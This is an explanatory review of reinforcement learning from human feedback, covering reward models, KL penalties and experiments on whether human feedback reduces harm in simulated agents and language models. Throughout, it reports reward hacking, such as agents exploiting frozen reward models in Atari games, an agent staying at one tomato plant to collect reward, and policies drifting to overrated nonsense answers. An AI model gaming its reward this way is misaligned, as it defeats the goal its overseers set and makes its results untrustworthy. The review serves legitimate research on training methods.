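A language model usually gets one score for a whole answer, so adding a constant raises the scores of long and short answers equally and doesn't change which is best. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes two further differences from the robot version. The model is already very capable at the start, instead of following a random policy, and its answer usually doesn't affect the next prompt.

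The standard recipe, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, has three stages:

1. **Demonstrations.** People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them.
2. **Reward model.** People rank several answers to the same prompt. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine at a time, and a ranking of nine answers supplies 36 comparisons. A second network learns from these to give each answer a score, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
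3. **Reinforcement learning.** The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The third stage usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is most often the model from the first stage. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

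Both averages are over the trained model's answers. The first is their average score from the reward model. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the answers have moved from the reference policy's. An answer that has become ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy loses β × ln 10, or about 2.3β points, while one that is equally likely loses nothing.

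The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that programs usually apply the reward model's score at the end of a language model's answer but spread the KL penalty over all the answer's tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and adjusts the policy directly on people's comparisons.

### People recognise what they cannot specify

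Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write that RLHF can reduce reward hacking compared with hand-written rewards, because people can convey a goal without writing it as a formula. Kaufmann and colleagues agree that feedback is often closer to the true objective, but note that researchers dispute how far this solves the problem.

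Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A hand-written reward would have to calculate how well the robot had done from its sensor data, which is very hard. But most people can tell whether scrambled eggs are good by looking at them.

The argument for human feedback assumes that judging behaviour is easier than specifying a reward for it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that judging should at least be easier than producing something good, because a judge has to assess only one possibility rather than search a vast number of them.

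*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) is more closely related to the problem of writing a reward, because it compares judging a given answer with listing the acceptable answers in advance. Language models that wrote such lists left out some acceptable answers, and the paper likens this to the way people recognise things they can't recall. It also discusses a conflicting result, in which language models were better at writing software tests than at telling which tests were correct. Both results concern language models, so they are only indirect evidence about people.

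People may also fail to notice the harm. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to check the recorded steps of an AI agent that operates a computer. With an ordinary display, people missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

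People giving feedback cannot see some harms, however carefully they look. Christiano's group used simulated robots whose hand-written rewards penalised high torque, the twisting force at a joint. The group removed this penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. That was reasonable for their experiment, but the designers of the football-playing robot had added a torque penalty to protect its knees. A rater would probably have preferred whichever robot ran better, even if it was wearing out its joints.

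Human feedback helps most with harms that are easy to see but hard to define. When a sensor can measure a harm that people can't see, a hand-written penalty is likely to work better, and a designer can use both.

### People judge the whole outcome

Someone who watches a whole run can account for harms that no designer listed. This helps only if the person sees the outcome and the reward model correctly represents the preference behind their choice.

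Clips of one or two seconds often don't show the outcome. Knox and colleagues describe two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it avoids a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because only the second car has touched anything, but most people would surely prefer the second clip.

People seem to consider what will happen after a clip ends, but the standard Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for this. Suppose each step earns a reward of −1. One clip shows a robot taking two steps towards its goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each one equally often.

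Knox and colleagues propose replacing the total with *regret*, which measures how much worse the agent has done than it could have. For a clip that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in state $s_k$, where chance plays no part,

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_0)-\left[\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_k)\right].$$

$V^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent can still earn from state $s$. The robot that walked towards its goal has a regret of 0. The other robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back, so its regret is 4. With regret in place of the totals, the formula predicts that about 98 per cent of people will prefer the first robot.

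The researchers tested the two formulas on 1,812 choices by 50 people in the delivery task. Guessing gave an average loss of 0.69, the standard formula 0.62 and the regret formula 0.57. Regret therefore describes these people's choices better than the standard formula, though far from perfectly. The regret formula also assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is more difficult in harder tasks.

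This problem is smaller for language models because raters normally see the whole answer. But they don't see what happens if someone acts on it. OpenAI at first asked InstructGPT's contractors whether answers were potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answers. Casper and colleagues point out that long conversations take more effort to judge, so a company with a fixed budget has to choose between including them and collecting more or better comparisons.

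Even a thoughtful judgement of the whole answer is recorded as a single choice. If one person rejects an answer because it is rude and another because it is wrong, the record is the same. Lambert notes that a reward model at best compresses many considerations into one number, and that people's preferences can shift as they work through a long series of examples. The reward model can sometimes recover the reasons by comparing many choices, as in the vase example, but only if the data include pairs that separate one reason from another.

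### Fresh comparisons catch new exploits

An agent that finds a flaw in a fixed reward can exploit it until training ends. In the 2017 algorithm, people keep judging the agent's latest behaviour, so if it starts doing something absurd, they can rate that behaviour poorly and the reward model changes.

When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the tennis-like game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. They concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

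Designers can also revise a hand-written reward after watching the agent, as the groups behind the driving rewards did. Comparisons have an advantage because people only have to prefer a clip without the fault, instead of diagnosing it and writing a correction.

People have to see a fault before their feedback can correct it. Suppose that a dangerous move appears in one clip in 1,000, and that people compare 700 pairs of clips chosen at random. The chance that none of the 1,400 clips shows the move is about 25 per cent. If the move earns a high reward, the agent will make it more often and people will probably see it soon, but a rare accident that earns nothing may stay rare enough to miss.

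The timing of the comparisons also matters. Christiano's group asked for fewer as training went on, with the rate falling by about half each time the number of training steps doubled. This is a sensible way to give the agent a good reward early, but agents usually find their cleverest exploits late. For InstructGPT, most comparisons used answers from models trained on demonstrations, and only some used answers from models already trained with reinforcement learning. The contractors therefore saw relatively little of the behaviour that the reward model encouraged.

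People also compare behaviours only after the agent has acted, and by then a real robot may already have broken the vase. Frye and Feige argue that learning a reward from people does not by itself make exploration safe, because the agent may try dangerous actions repeatedly while it learns to maximise that reward. Their agent sometimes pauses in unfamiliar surroundings and asks a person to choose between two actions before it takes either. This can prevent an accident if the person is available and recognises the danger.

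### The reference policy keeps the model near ordinary behaviour

The KL penalty lowers the reward for answers that the reference policy would hardly ever give, much like the penalty that kept Laidlaw's simulated drivers close to normal driving. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, explains that the reference policy carries information about fluent writing, following instructions and what counts as a reasonable answer.

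The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the original probability of each answer by an amount that grows with its score. If the original probability was zero, it stays at zero.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One is ordinary, one is better, and one is nonsense that the reward model overrates. The reference policy gives the nonsense once in a million attempts.

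| Answer | Reference policy | Score | Trained, β = 1 | Trained, β = 0.5 | Trained, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 76.8% | 54.2% | 0.2% |
| Better | 10% | 1 | 23.2% | 44.5% | 1.1% |
| Nonsense | 0.0001% | 5 | 0.01% | 1.3% | 98.7% |

With a strong penalty, the nonsense stays rare, but the better answer only becomes about twice as likely. Halving β makes the better answer more common but also produces a little nonsense. Halving it again makes almost every answer nonsense. A suitable β exists here, but the designer needs to know about the nonsense to choose that β with confidence. Real training also only approximates the exact solution.

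Results differ on how well the penalty works. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) says that it can reduce reward hacking considerably, but that it also restricts what the model can learn and can make the results worse. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried four penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1, as well as no penalty, and found similar reward hacking every time. The reward in that test came from a language model judge instead of people's comparisons. A very large β would have stopped the reward hacking, because it would have left the model almost unchanged. The useful question is whether any setting stops reward hacking while still letting the model improve.

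*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes steering training towards policies for which the reward model is likely to be more accurate. This worked better than a KL penalty across its experiments. Resetting the reference policy during training also helped.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a last resort, because it limits how far a faulty reward can move the model but does not correct the reward. The paper notes that some recent large-scale training has done without the penalty, although one of its examples used rewards based on fixed rules instead of human judgement. According to Lambert, most RLHF still includes the penalty as of 2026.

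The argument also depends on ordinary behaviour being safe. As in Laidlaw's simulations, the penalty doesn't reduce harm that the reference policy already causes. It can even slow the correction of that harm when people mark it down in their comparisons.

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy also doesn't depend on human comparisons, since Laidlaw and colleagues combined a similar one with a hand-written reward. The 2017 agents learned from comparisons without a human-like reference policy to stay close to. If a model trained with RLHF does less harm than one trained on a hand-written reward alone, the penalty or the demonstrations used to train the reference policy may be part of the reason. An experiment to measure what the comparisons add would have to give both models the same starting point and the same penalty.

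## Does human feedback reduce harm in simulated agents and robots?

Human feedback has made simulated agents safer in several experiments, but these often compared it with a reward that was deliberately faulty or had no safety rule. Five experiments come close to directly comparing feedback with a hand-written reward, but none fully does.

Christiano and colleagues compared people's judgements with the built-in rewards of games and simulated robots. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added demonstrations by an expert player in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) counted dangerous events directly in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, as did Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used comparisons to repair faulty rewards.

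| Experiment | Feedback compared with | Measure | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | The built-in reward | Task score | People, and a program |
| Ibarz and colleagues | Copying demonstrations | Game score | Mostly a program |
| Rahtz and colleagues | A hand-written reward with a penalty for falling | Falls off a cliff | People |
| Chirra and colleagues | The correct safety rule, and no safety rule | Safety violations | A program |
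| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | RLHF from scratch, and other ways to handle a faulty reward | True reward, which includes some harms | A program |

Only Rahtz's group both measured danger and relied on people's labels, but they also changed how the agent learned.

### Can feedback replace a built-in reward?

Christiano's group hid the built-in reward from the agent and used it only to score the results. In eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary training on the built-in reward, although the results were less stable. As a benchmark, the group also replaced the person with a program that always picked the clip with the higher built-in reward. People's comparisons were usually only slightly less useful than the program's.

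In one task with a walking robot called Ant, people's comparisons worked better than the program's. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this helped it learn. The built-in reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

Feedback worked less well in seven Atari games, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents improved a lot but never matched agents trained on the game score, even when the program supplied the labels. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on people's comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

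Human feedback worked better than the game's score in Enduro, a racing game. An agent that tries random moves hardly ever overtakes another car, so it seldom receives the points for overtaking that it could learn from. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their choices beat the one trained on the score. However, another learning algorithm did about as well with the score alone. The score was therefore a reasonable reward, but it was hard to learn from with the first algorithm.

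Each result for human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. A bigger problem for the question of harm is that the researchers used the built-in reward as the correct measure of performance. If they had used CoastRunners, the boat circling in the lagoon would have scored highest, and people who preferred a boat that finished the race would have been counted as wrong.

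In Ibarz's experiments with the game Montezuma's Revenge, the human labeller marked down clips in which the character died, although the game score has no penalty for dying. Partly for this reason, the resulting reward model matched the game score poorly. Yet the labeller was doing what supporters of human feedback hope people will do, which is object to outcomes that the score ignores.

Christiano's group also taught behaviour for which no reward existed. With 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time, they trained a simulated robot to do backflips and land upright each time. With about 1,300 comparisons, they trained a car in the game Enduro to drive level with other cars instead of overtaking them, which it did much of the time, though changes in the background confused it. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and judged the results by eye. These examples support the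 claim that people can convey a goal without writing a formula, but the researchers did not count collisions or falls.

### What happens when the comparisons stop?

When Christiano's group collected comparisons only at the start of training, the result in Pong was endless rallies. Careless raters cannot explain this, because a program supplied the labels in that test. Ibarz and colleagues looked at the problem more closely in nine Atari games. Their agents first copied an expert's play and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons spread throughout training. The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

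The new agents did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should make the task easier by giving them a reward that doesn't change. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. The reward model's score kept rising in those three games while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly and there were no new comparisons to correct it.

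The researchers found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. With continuing feedback, the game score still fell at times while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors, but the score recovered. A temporary fall does no harm in an Atari game, but a robot could do damage before the next batch of comparisons corrected its reward model.

Some of the benefit may come from continued supervision rather than from the comparisons, since designers can also revise a hand-written reward during training.

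### Can an agent learn about a cliff without falling off it?

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to avoid a cliff by falling off it. Rahtz and colleagues tested a method called ReQueST that aims to avoid this. It has five steps:

1. People explore the environment while trying to stay out of danger.
2. A neural network learns from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after any series of actions. This network serves as a learned simulator.
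3. The simulator produces imagined video clips. A person draws a curve for each clip to show how good or bad each moment is, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a reward model learns from the curves.
4. The system searches for imagined clips that the reward model scores very high or very low, and the person rates these too. This can expose mistakes that an agent would otherwise exploit.
5. The agent enters the environment. It imagines 128 random runs of 100 steps, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, takes its first 50 actions, and then plans again.

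The environment was a simulated 3D arena without walls, where the agent had to eat up to three apples and could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring it. Drawing the curves took only another 10 hours, because a few hundred curves were enough. The contractors gave more reward for being closer to an apple and negative reward for being near the edge.

For comparison, the researchers trained a standard agent on a hand-written reward of 1 point per apple and −1 for a fall. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and contractors caused most of those while exploring. The trained ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average.

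The researchers also removed every recording in which a contractor fell, then repeated the whole process with new curves. The resulting agent was about as safe as the earlier one, so it could learn to avoid the edge even though its simulator was never trained on a fall.

This is the best evidence that people's judgements can help to prevent dangerous events, but it doesn't cleanly compare feedback with a hand-written reward. The standard agent already lost a point for each fall, but it still fell because it had to learn by experience, while the ReQueST agent could make its mistakes in the learned simulator. Isolating the effect of feedback would require training another agent in the same simulator with a hand-written reward, and none of the comparisons did this.

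Human feedback was practical because the learned simulator produces only images. It is hard to write a program that works out the distance to an apple from an image, but a person can see it at a glance.

The reward learned from people's curves also needed a hand-written correction. The curves rewarded being near an apple, so the best policy would have been to walk up to one and stand there instead of eating it. The researchers added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward was at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which usually meant that the agent had eaten the apple.

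The penalty for falling was also hard to set. When the researchers raised it to 5 or 10 points, the standard agent's training failed to converge. Knox's group gave a similar reason for the low crash penalties in self-driving research.

### Can feedback teach a safety rule?

Chirra and colleagues kept a hand-written reward for the task and used feedback only for safety. In *constrained* reinforcement learning, the designer specifies a reward and a separate cost, and the agent looks for the policy that solves

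$$\max_\pi J^r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^c(\pi)\le c_{\max}.$$

$J^r$ is the expected total reward, $J^c$ is the expected total cost, and $c_{\max}$ is the most cost the designer will accept. For a self-driving car, the reward might be for a short journey, and the cost might be 1 for each moment of dangerous driving and 0 otherwise. The reward is easy to write, but the cost is much harder because it has to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and everything else people consider unsafe.

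In their method, an evaluator watches a run, which the program has cut into segments, and marks a segment as unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. The label does not say which moment was dangerous. The method therefore gives every moment in the segment the same label and estimates how safe a situation $s$ is from

$$p(s)=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s)+n_{\text{unsafe}}(s)},$$

where $n_{\text{safe}}$ and $n_{\text{unsafe}}$ count how often the situation appears in safe and unsafe segments. If $p$ is below one half, the situation has a cost of 1.

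Suppose a car drives along an empty road in 30 safe segments and 10 unsafe ones. Then $p$ is 0.75, and the road counts as safe. Running a red light appears only in unsafe segments, so its $p$ is 0. But if cars usually approach a junction just before they run the light, the approach may also appear mostly in unsafe segments, and the method will classify it as dangerous. Such errors make the agent too cautious rather than too reckless, but this is guaranteed only if the labels cover every situation and the evaluator never misses a danger. People do miss dangers, so the guarantee can fail.

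The table gives results for six simulated tasks in which any violation was unacceptable. The first three limit where the agent can go, and the last three limit its speed. The violation rate is the share of steps on which the agent broke the rule.

| Task | Violations with the correct rule | Violations with the learned rule | Return with the learned rule, relative to the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
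| Point Circle | 0.40% | 1.90% | 80% |
| Car Circle | 0.84% | 0.54% | 65% |
| Blocked Swimmer | 3.91% | 0.01% | 71% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.42% | 0.06% | 76% |
| Hopper | 0.19% | 0.29% | 83% |
| Walker2d | 0.16% | 0.05% | 94% |

The learned rule kept violations below 2 per cent in all six tasks but earned a lower return than the correct rule. Extra caution probably explains part of the difference. The comparison also favours the correct rule, because its figures come from its best run, while those for the learned rule are averages over six runs.

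The researchers then tested agents in three highway scenarios: changing lanes, dealing with a blocked path, and overtaking on a two-lane road. Agents with the learned rule were about as safe as agents with the correct one, and much safer than agents that only maximised the reward. The gap with the reward-only agents is unsurprising, since they had no information about safety, but it shows what feedback could add when nobody can write the safety rule.

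In another test, the system learned a safety rule from labels on one simulated robot's behaviour. The researchers then used that rule to train a robot with a different body, without collecting new labels. The second robot broke the rule on 0.18 per cent of steps, compared with 0.63 per cent when it trained on the correct rule instead. The system had apparently learned about dangers in the task from the labels, not just about the first robot's habits.

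A script with access to the correct cost supplied all of these labels. In the driving scenarios it labelled each step separately, because the untrained cars drove so badly that almost any longer segment would have been unsafe. Asking people to do this would be expensive, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs to be tested with people.

### Can feedback repair a hand-written reward?

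Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the usual method of repairing a reward, trial and error, slow and ad hoc. They cite a 2023 paper by Booth and colleagues, *The perils of trial-and-error reward design*, whose subtitle includes two of these perils, overfitting (the reward suits only the set-up it was tuned on) and invalid task specifications (the reward describes the wrong task).

Their own method, *preference-based reward repair*, keeps the designer's reward and learns a correction $g$ from comparisons:

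$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s')+g(s,a,s').$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are the situations before and after action $a$. The correction starts at zero. In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward, compares its runs with those of a reference policy, and adjusts $g$ to fit all the comparisons so far.

Suppose a delivery robot can take four routes:

| Route | Proxy reward | True reward |
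|---|---|---|
| Through the flower bed | 10 | 0 |
| Along the road (reference policy) | 2 | 5 |
| Across the car park | 8 | 9 |
| Around the back | 1 | 3 |

With the proxy reward, the robot drives through the flower bed. A person compares this with the reference policy, which takes the road, and prefers the road. The correction could match that preference by raising the reward for the road above 10, but the robot would then copy the reference policy. If the correction lowers the reward for the flower bed below 2, the car park has the highest reward, and the robot finds the best route after one comparison. With 100 routes and pairs chosen at random, it would take 50 comparisons on average to get one that included the flower bed.

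Because faulty rewards are usually too generous, the method favours lowering the reward for bad behaviour. It does this by minimising

$$L_{\text{pref}}(r_{\text{proxy}}+g)+\lambda_1\underset{\text{proxy right}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau_b)^2+g(\tau_w)^2\right]+\lambda_2\underset{\text{proxy wrong}}{\text{mean}}\left[g(\tau_b)^2\right].$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the ordinary RLHF loss, applied to the repaired reward. The person preferred run $\tau_b$ to run $\tau_w$, and $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run. The second term penalises any correction where the original proxy already ranked the two runs correctly. Where the proxy ranked them wrongly, the third term penalises changes to the better run, so most of the correction falls on the worse one. Both extra terms fade as comparisons accumulate, in case the assumption that the proxy is too generous is wrong.

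The method can also stop too early. Suppose the route around the back is really worth 12. After the first correction, the robot crosses the car park. The person prefers this to the road, but the reward already ranks the car park higher, so the reward stays the same and the robot never tries the back. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, but the proof assumes error-free comparisons of every possible pair of runs.

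### How well did the repairs work?

The researchers tested the method on three tasks from the simulators that Pan's group used, and on a fourth in a small grid world where an agent waters tomato plants.

| Task | True objective | Fault in the proxy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short journeys | Rewards average speed | 361 |
| Pandemic | Balance health, the economy and political cost | Omits political cost | 6,241 |
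| Diabetes | The patient's health | Favours cheap treatment | 1,521 |
| Tomatoes | Water every plant | Gives reward for standing at a sprinkler, where the plants only look watered | 361 |

After two rounds, reward repair did substantially better than every alternative in three of the four tasks, and in traffic it tied with RLHF that learned a reward from scratch. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks, and its agents outperformed the reference policy in each. The first results came from three runs per method, so the researchers later added six more. The advantage was statistically significant in at least one round in every task except traffic.

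RLHF from scratch could sometimes catch up with enough comparisons, but its results rose and fell as the number of comparisons grew. A designer who cannot measure the true reward would not know which version to keep.

In the tomato task, RLHF from scratch learned a faulty reward from 1,800 preference comparisons that were correct on average. In many of the pairs, the better run visited more plants, so RLHF learned to reward the agent whenever it entered a square with a plant. The agent then stayed at one plant and collected the reward repeatedly, much as the boat in CoastRunners circled its three targets.

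An earlier repair method failed in the same task for a different reason. It compared only the agent's own runs, which always headed for the sprinkler, so the comparisons gave information about the plants on the way but not about the rest of the grid. Comparing the agent with a reference policy avoids this problem, and the reference policy need not be good. A randomly generated one worked about as well because it behaved differently from the agent.

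Reward repair needs a useful proxy reward to start from. When the researchers replaced the tomato proxy with a random reward, the method failed to reach near-optimal performance, and they suggest learning from scratch in such cases. In the diabetes task, a new agent trained on the repaired reward did well at first but got worse after much longer training. The repair had removed the faults that earlier agents exploited, but the extra training probably exposed others.

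The experiment supports combining the two sources of reward. A hand-written reward contains a lot of information about the task, and correcting its worst mistakes takes fewer comparisons than replacing it.

### Is the patient's health the goal or the proxy?

In the diabetes task of Pan and colleagues, cost is the true objective and health is the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell's group swaps the two, as Laidlaw's group had done. Pan's summary of the task is confusing because it lists the objective as minimising health risk but describes the fault as "risk in place of cost". The fuller description makes the original roles clear.

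Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they use the settings of both earlier papers, but they probably took the swap from Laidlaw's group, whose software they built on.

This matters because all the comparisons come from a program that knows the true reward. In the later version, the program prefers the healthier patient, so its feedback corrects a reward that neglected the patient. In Pan's version, it would prefer the cheaper treatment, and its feedback would push the agent to save money even if the patient's health suffered. The method could score well in both cases, so its results show that comparisons can transfer an objective to an agent, but not that people would choose the objective that protects the patient.

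### What changes when people give the labels?

Simulated labels can contain random errors, which become rarer as the difference between two runs grows. Hatgis-Kessell's group tested reward repair with noisier labels in the tomato task. A slight increase in noise made no difference, but doubling the noise made the results worse. With doubled noise, a pair that the program had labelled correctly 90 per cent of the time was labelled correctly only 75 per cent of the time.

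People would also find the comparisons harder than a program does. Hatgis-Kessell's group used whole runs in three of the tasks. In the diabetes task, they split each 20-day run into three parts, so a person would have to compare records almost a week long, with a reading every five minutes. Only a specialist could do this well, and the researchers say collecting so many expert judgements would be too expensive.

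People's mistakes can also follow a pattern. Ibarz and colleagues compared human labels with those from a program that knew the game score. The human labels led to a higher score in only one of the nine games and to clearly lower scores in three. Labellers tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, apparently to encourage it. The agent instead learned to repeat the same fruitless movements because they now earned reward.

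People's beliefs about an agent can affect how they judge its safety. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed people pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route, but in one the car drove faster and had less room for error. Before choosing between clips, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing.

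The analysis covered 138 people, 46 in each of three groups. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving. The effect was small but statistically significant, and neither group differed significantly from those who had watched nothing. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, so it may not reflect how people answer when they are less sure.

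Whether a preference for caution is right depends on how well the car will drive after training, because a fast route along a cliff is better for a perfect driver but terrible for a clumsy one. Dandekar and colleagues tested this in a small grid world with cliffs, where the agent sometimes acted at random. The labels came from a program with its own assumed rate of random actions.

| Agent's random actions | Average return if the labels assume none | Average return if the labels assume the true rate |
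|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −7.36 |

For the two clumsiest agents, labels based on the assumption of perfect control led to lower returns, because the agents learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell. These labels worked better for the agent that acted randomly 10 per cent of the time, so an accurate belief does not always give the best result. Too much caution also reduced returns, from 7.92 to 3.47 for an agent that never acted randomly but had labels based on the assumption of 50 per cent random actions.

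Dandekar's team did not train a car on people's answers, so nobody knows which group's preferences would have led to safer driving. The team suggests telling labellers about an agent's known limitations, or showing them recent recordings of its behaviour before they compare clips.

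## Does human feedback reduce harm from language models?

Liu's only citation for "strong evidence" is the InstructGPT study. That study and later ones show that human feedback can make a model's answers less harmful, and works much better when people judge harm separately from helpfulness. But none directly compares harm under human feedback with harm under a hand-written reward.

### InstructGPT

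OpenAI chose its contractors with a screening test that favoured people good at spotting harmful answers and sensitive to what different groups would want. The training data covered about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations and 33,000 with ranked answers. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

The contractors then compared the models on prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons, and in 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. A second group of raters, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences.

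People can prefer an answer for many reasons that have nothing to do with harm. Ouyang and colleagues therefore also ran narrower tests:

| Test | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Adding facts that are not in a supplied text | 21% of answers, against 41% |
| Truthful and informative answers to misleading questions | More often, except for the smallest model |
| Toxic text, when asked to be respectful | About 25% less |
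| Toxic text, with no such request | About the same |
| Toxic text, when asked to be toxic | Much more |
| Bias | No improvement |

The evidence that human feedback makes models more truthful is fairly good, although the InstructGPT paper describes the gain on misleading questions as roughly a doubling in its introduction and as small in its results section. The evidence that human feedback reduces toxicity is weaker. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when told to be respectful but more toxic when told to be toxic, as we would expect if training had mainly taught it to follow instructions.

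The contractors' instructions help to explain this. When a user asked for something harmful, contractors were told to prioritise helpfulness while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned from judgements that favoured compliance. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually follow instructions, even when doing so could cause real-world harm. Liu also acknowledges that such models can produce harmful text on request.

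The model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic, though raters liked its answers least and it may simply have written very short ones. So InstructGPT's lower toxicity is not clearly due to the preference comparisons.

The baselines were GPT-3, the model trained on demonstrations, and two versions of GPT-3 trained on public collections of language tasks, so none had learned from a hand-written reward. The researchers also measured only text, not whether anyone acted on an answer and lost money or got hurt. Sexual, violent or abusive answers were too rare in ordinary use for them to find a significant difference between the models.

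### Human preferences against a written formula

An earlier OpenAI study comes closer to a direct comparison. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They collected about 65,000 comparisons between summaries and trained a reward model on them.

The usual automatic score for summaries is ROUGE, a proxy reward that measures how much of the wording overlaps with a reference summary written by a person. The simplest version counts single words, so if the reference is "the dog bit the man", then "the man bit the dog" gets full marks even though it reverses the meaning. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on summaries in which they had swapped the people's roles. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97 per cent of the time.

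To compare ROUGE with the reward model, the researchers had a model write several summaries of each post. They kept the summary with the highest ROUGE score and the one with the highest reward model score, then asked people how good the chosen summaries were. Choosing from more summaries optimises the score more strongly. As this optimisation increased, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model.

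ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched people's choices about 57 per cent of the time for summaries from models trained on demonstrations, but only about 50 per cent for summaries from the model trained on feedback, which is no better than chance.

This is good evidence that human preferences can be a better reward than a formula, because the starting model and selection method were the same and only the reward changed. The researchers selected summaries in this test instead of training a policy, but they cite earlier work by Böhm and colleagues in which people also preferred a policy trained on human ratings to one trained on ROUGE.

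The test by Stiennon and colleagues measured the quality of summaries, not harm. The two are related, because a summary that makes things up can mislead its reader, and people rated the feedback-trained models as more accurate than those trained on demonstrations. But a faithful summary of an offensive post may be offensive too. The researchers warned that their models could produce offensive text and recommended studying the potential harms before anyone used the models.

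The reward model also scored long summaries too highly, and optimising too strongly for its score eventually made the summaries worse, as optimising for ROUGE did.

### Do general preferences make a model safer?

If people prefer harmless answers, training on their overall preferences should reduce harm without any special effort. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested this on four small language models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic collected to make models helpful and harmless. They tested each model before training, after it had learned to imitate the preferred answers, and after either RLHF or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model.

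The models became better at recognising immoral acts. At first they failed to call a wrong act wrong 56.8 per cent of the time, and this fell to 38.3 per cent with RLHF and 40.3 per cent with DPO. Toxicity hardly changed. The other results were worse after training:

- Agreement with statements that stereotype a group rose from under 40 per cent to over 80 per cent.
- Accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by about a quarter.
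- Leaks of private information that the user had asked the model to protect rose by 12 per cent.

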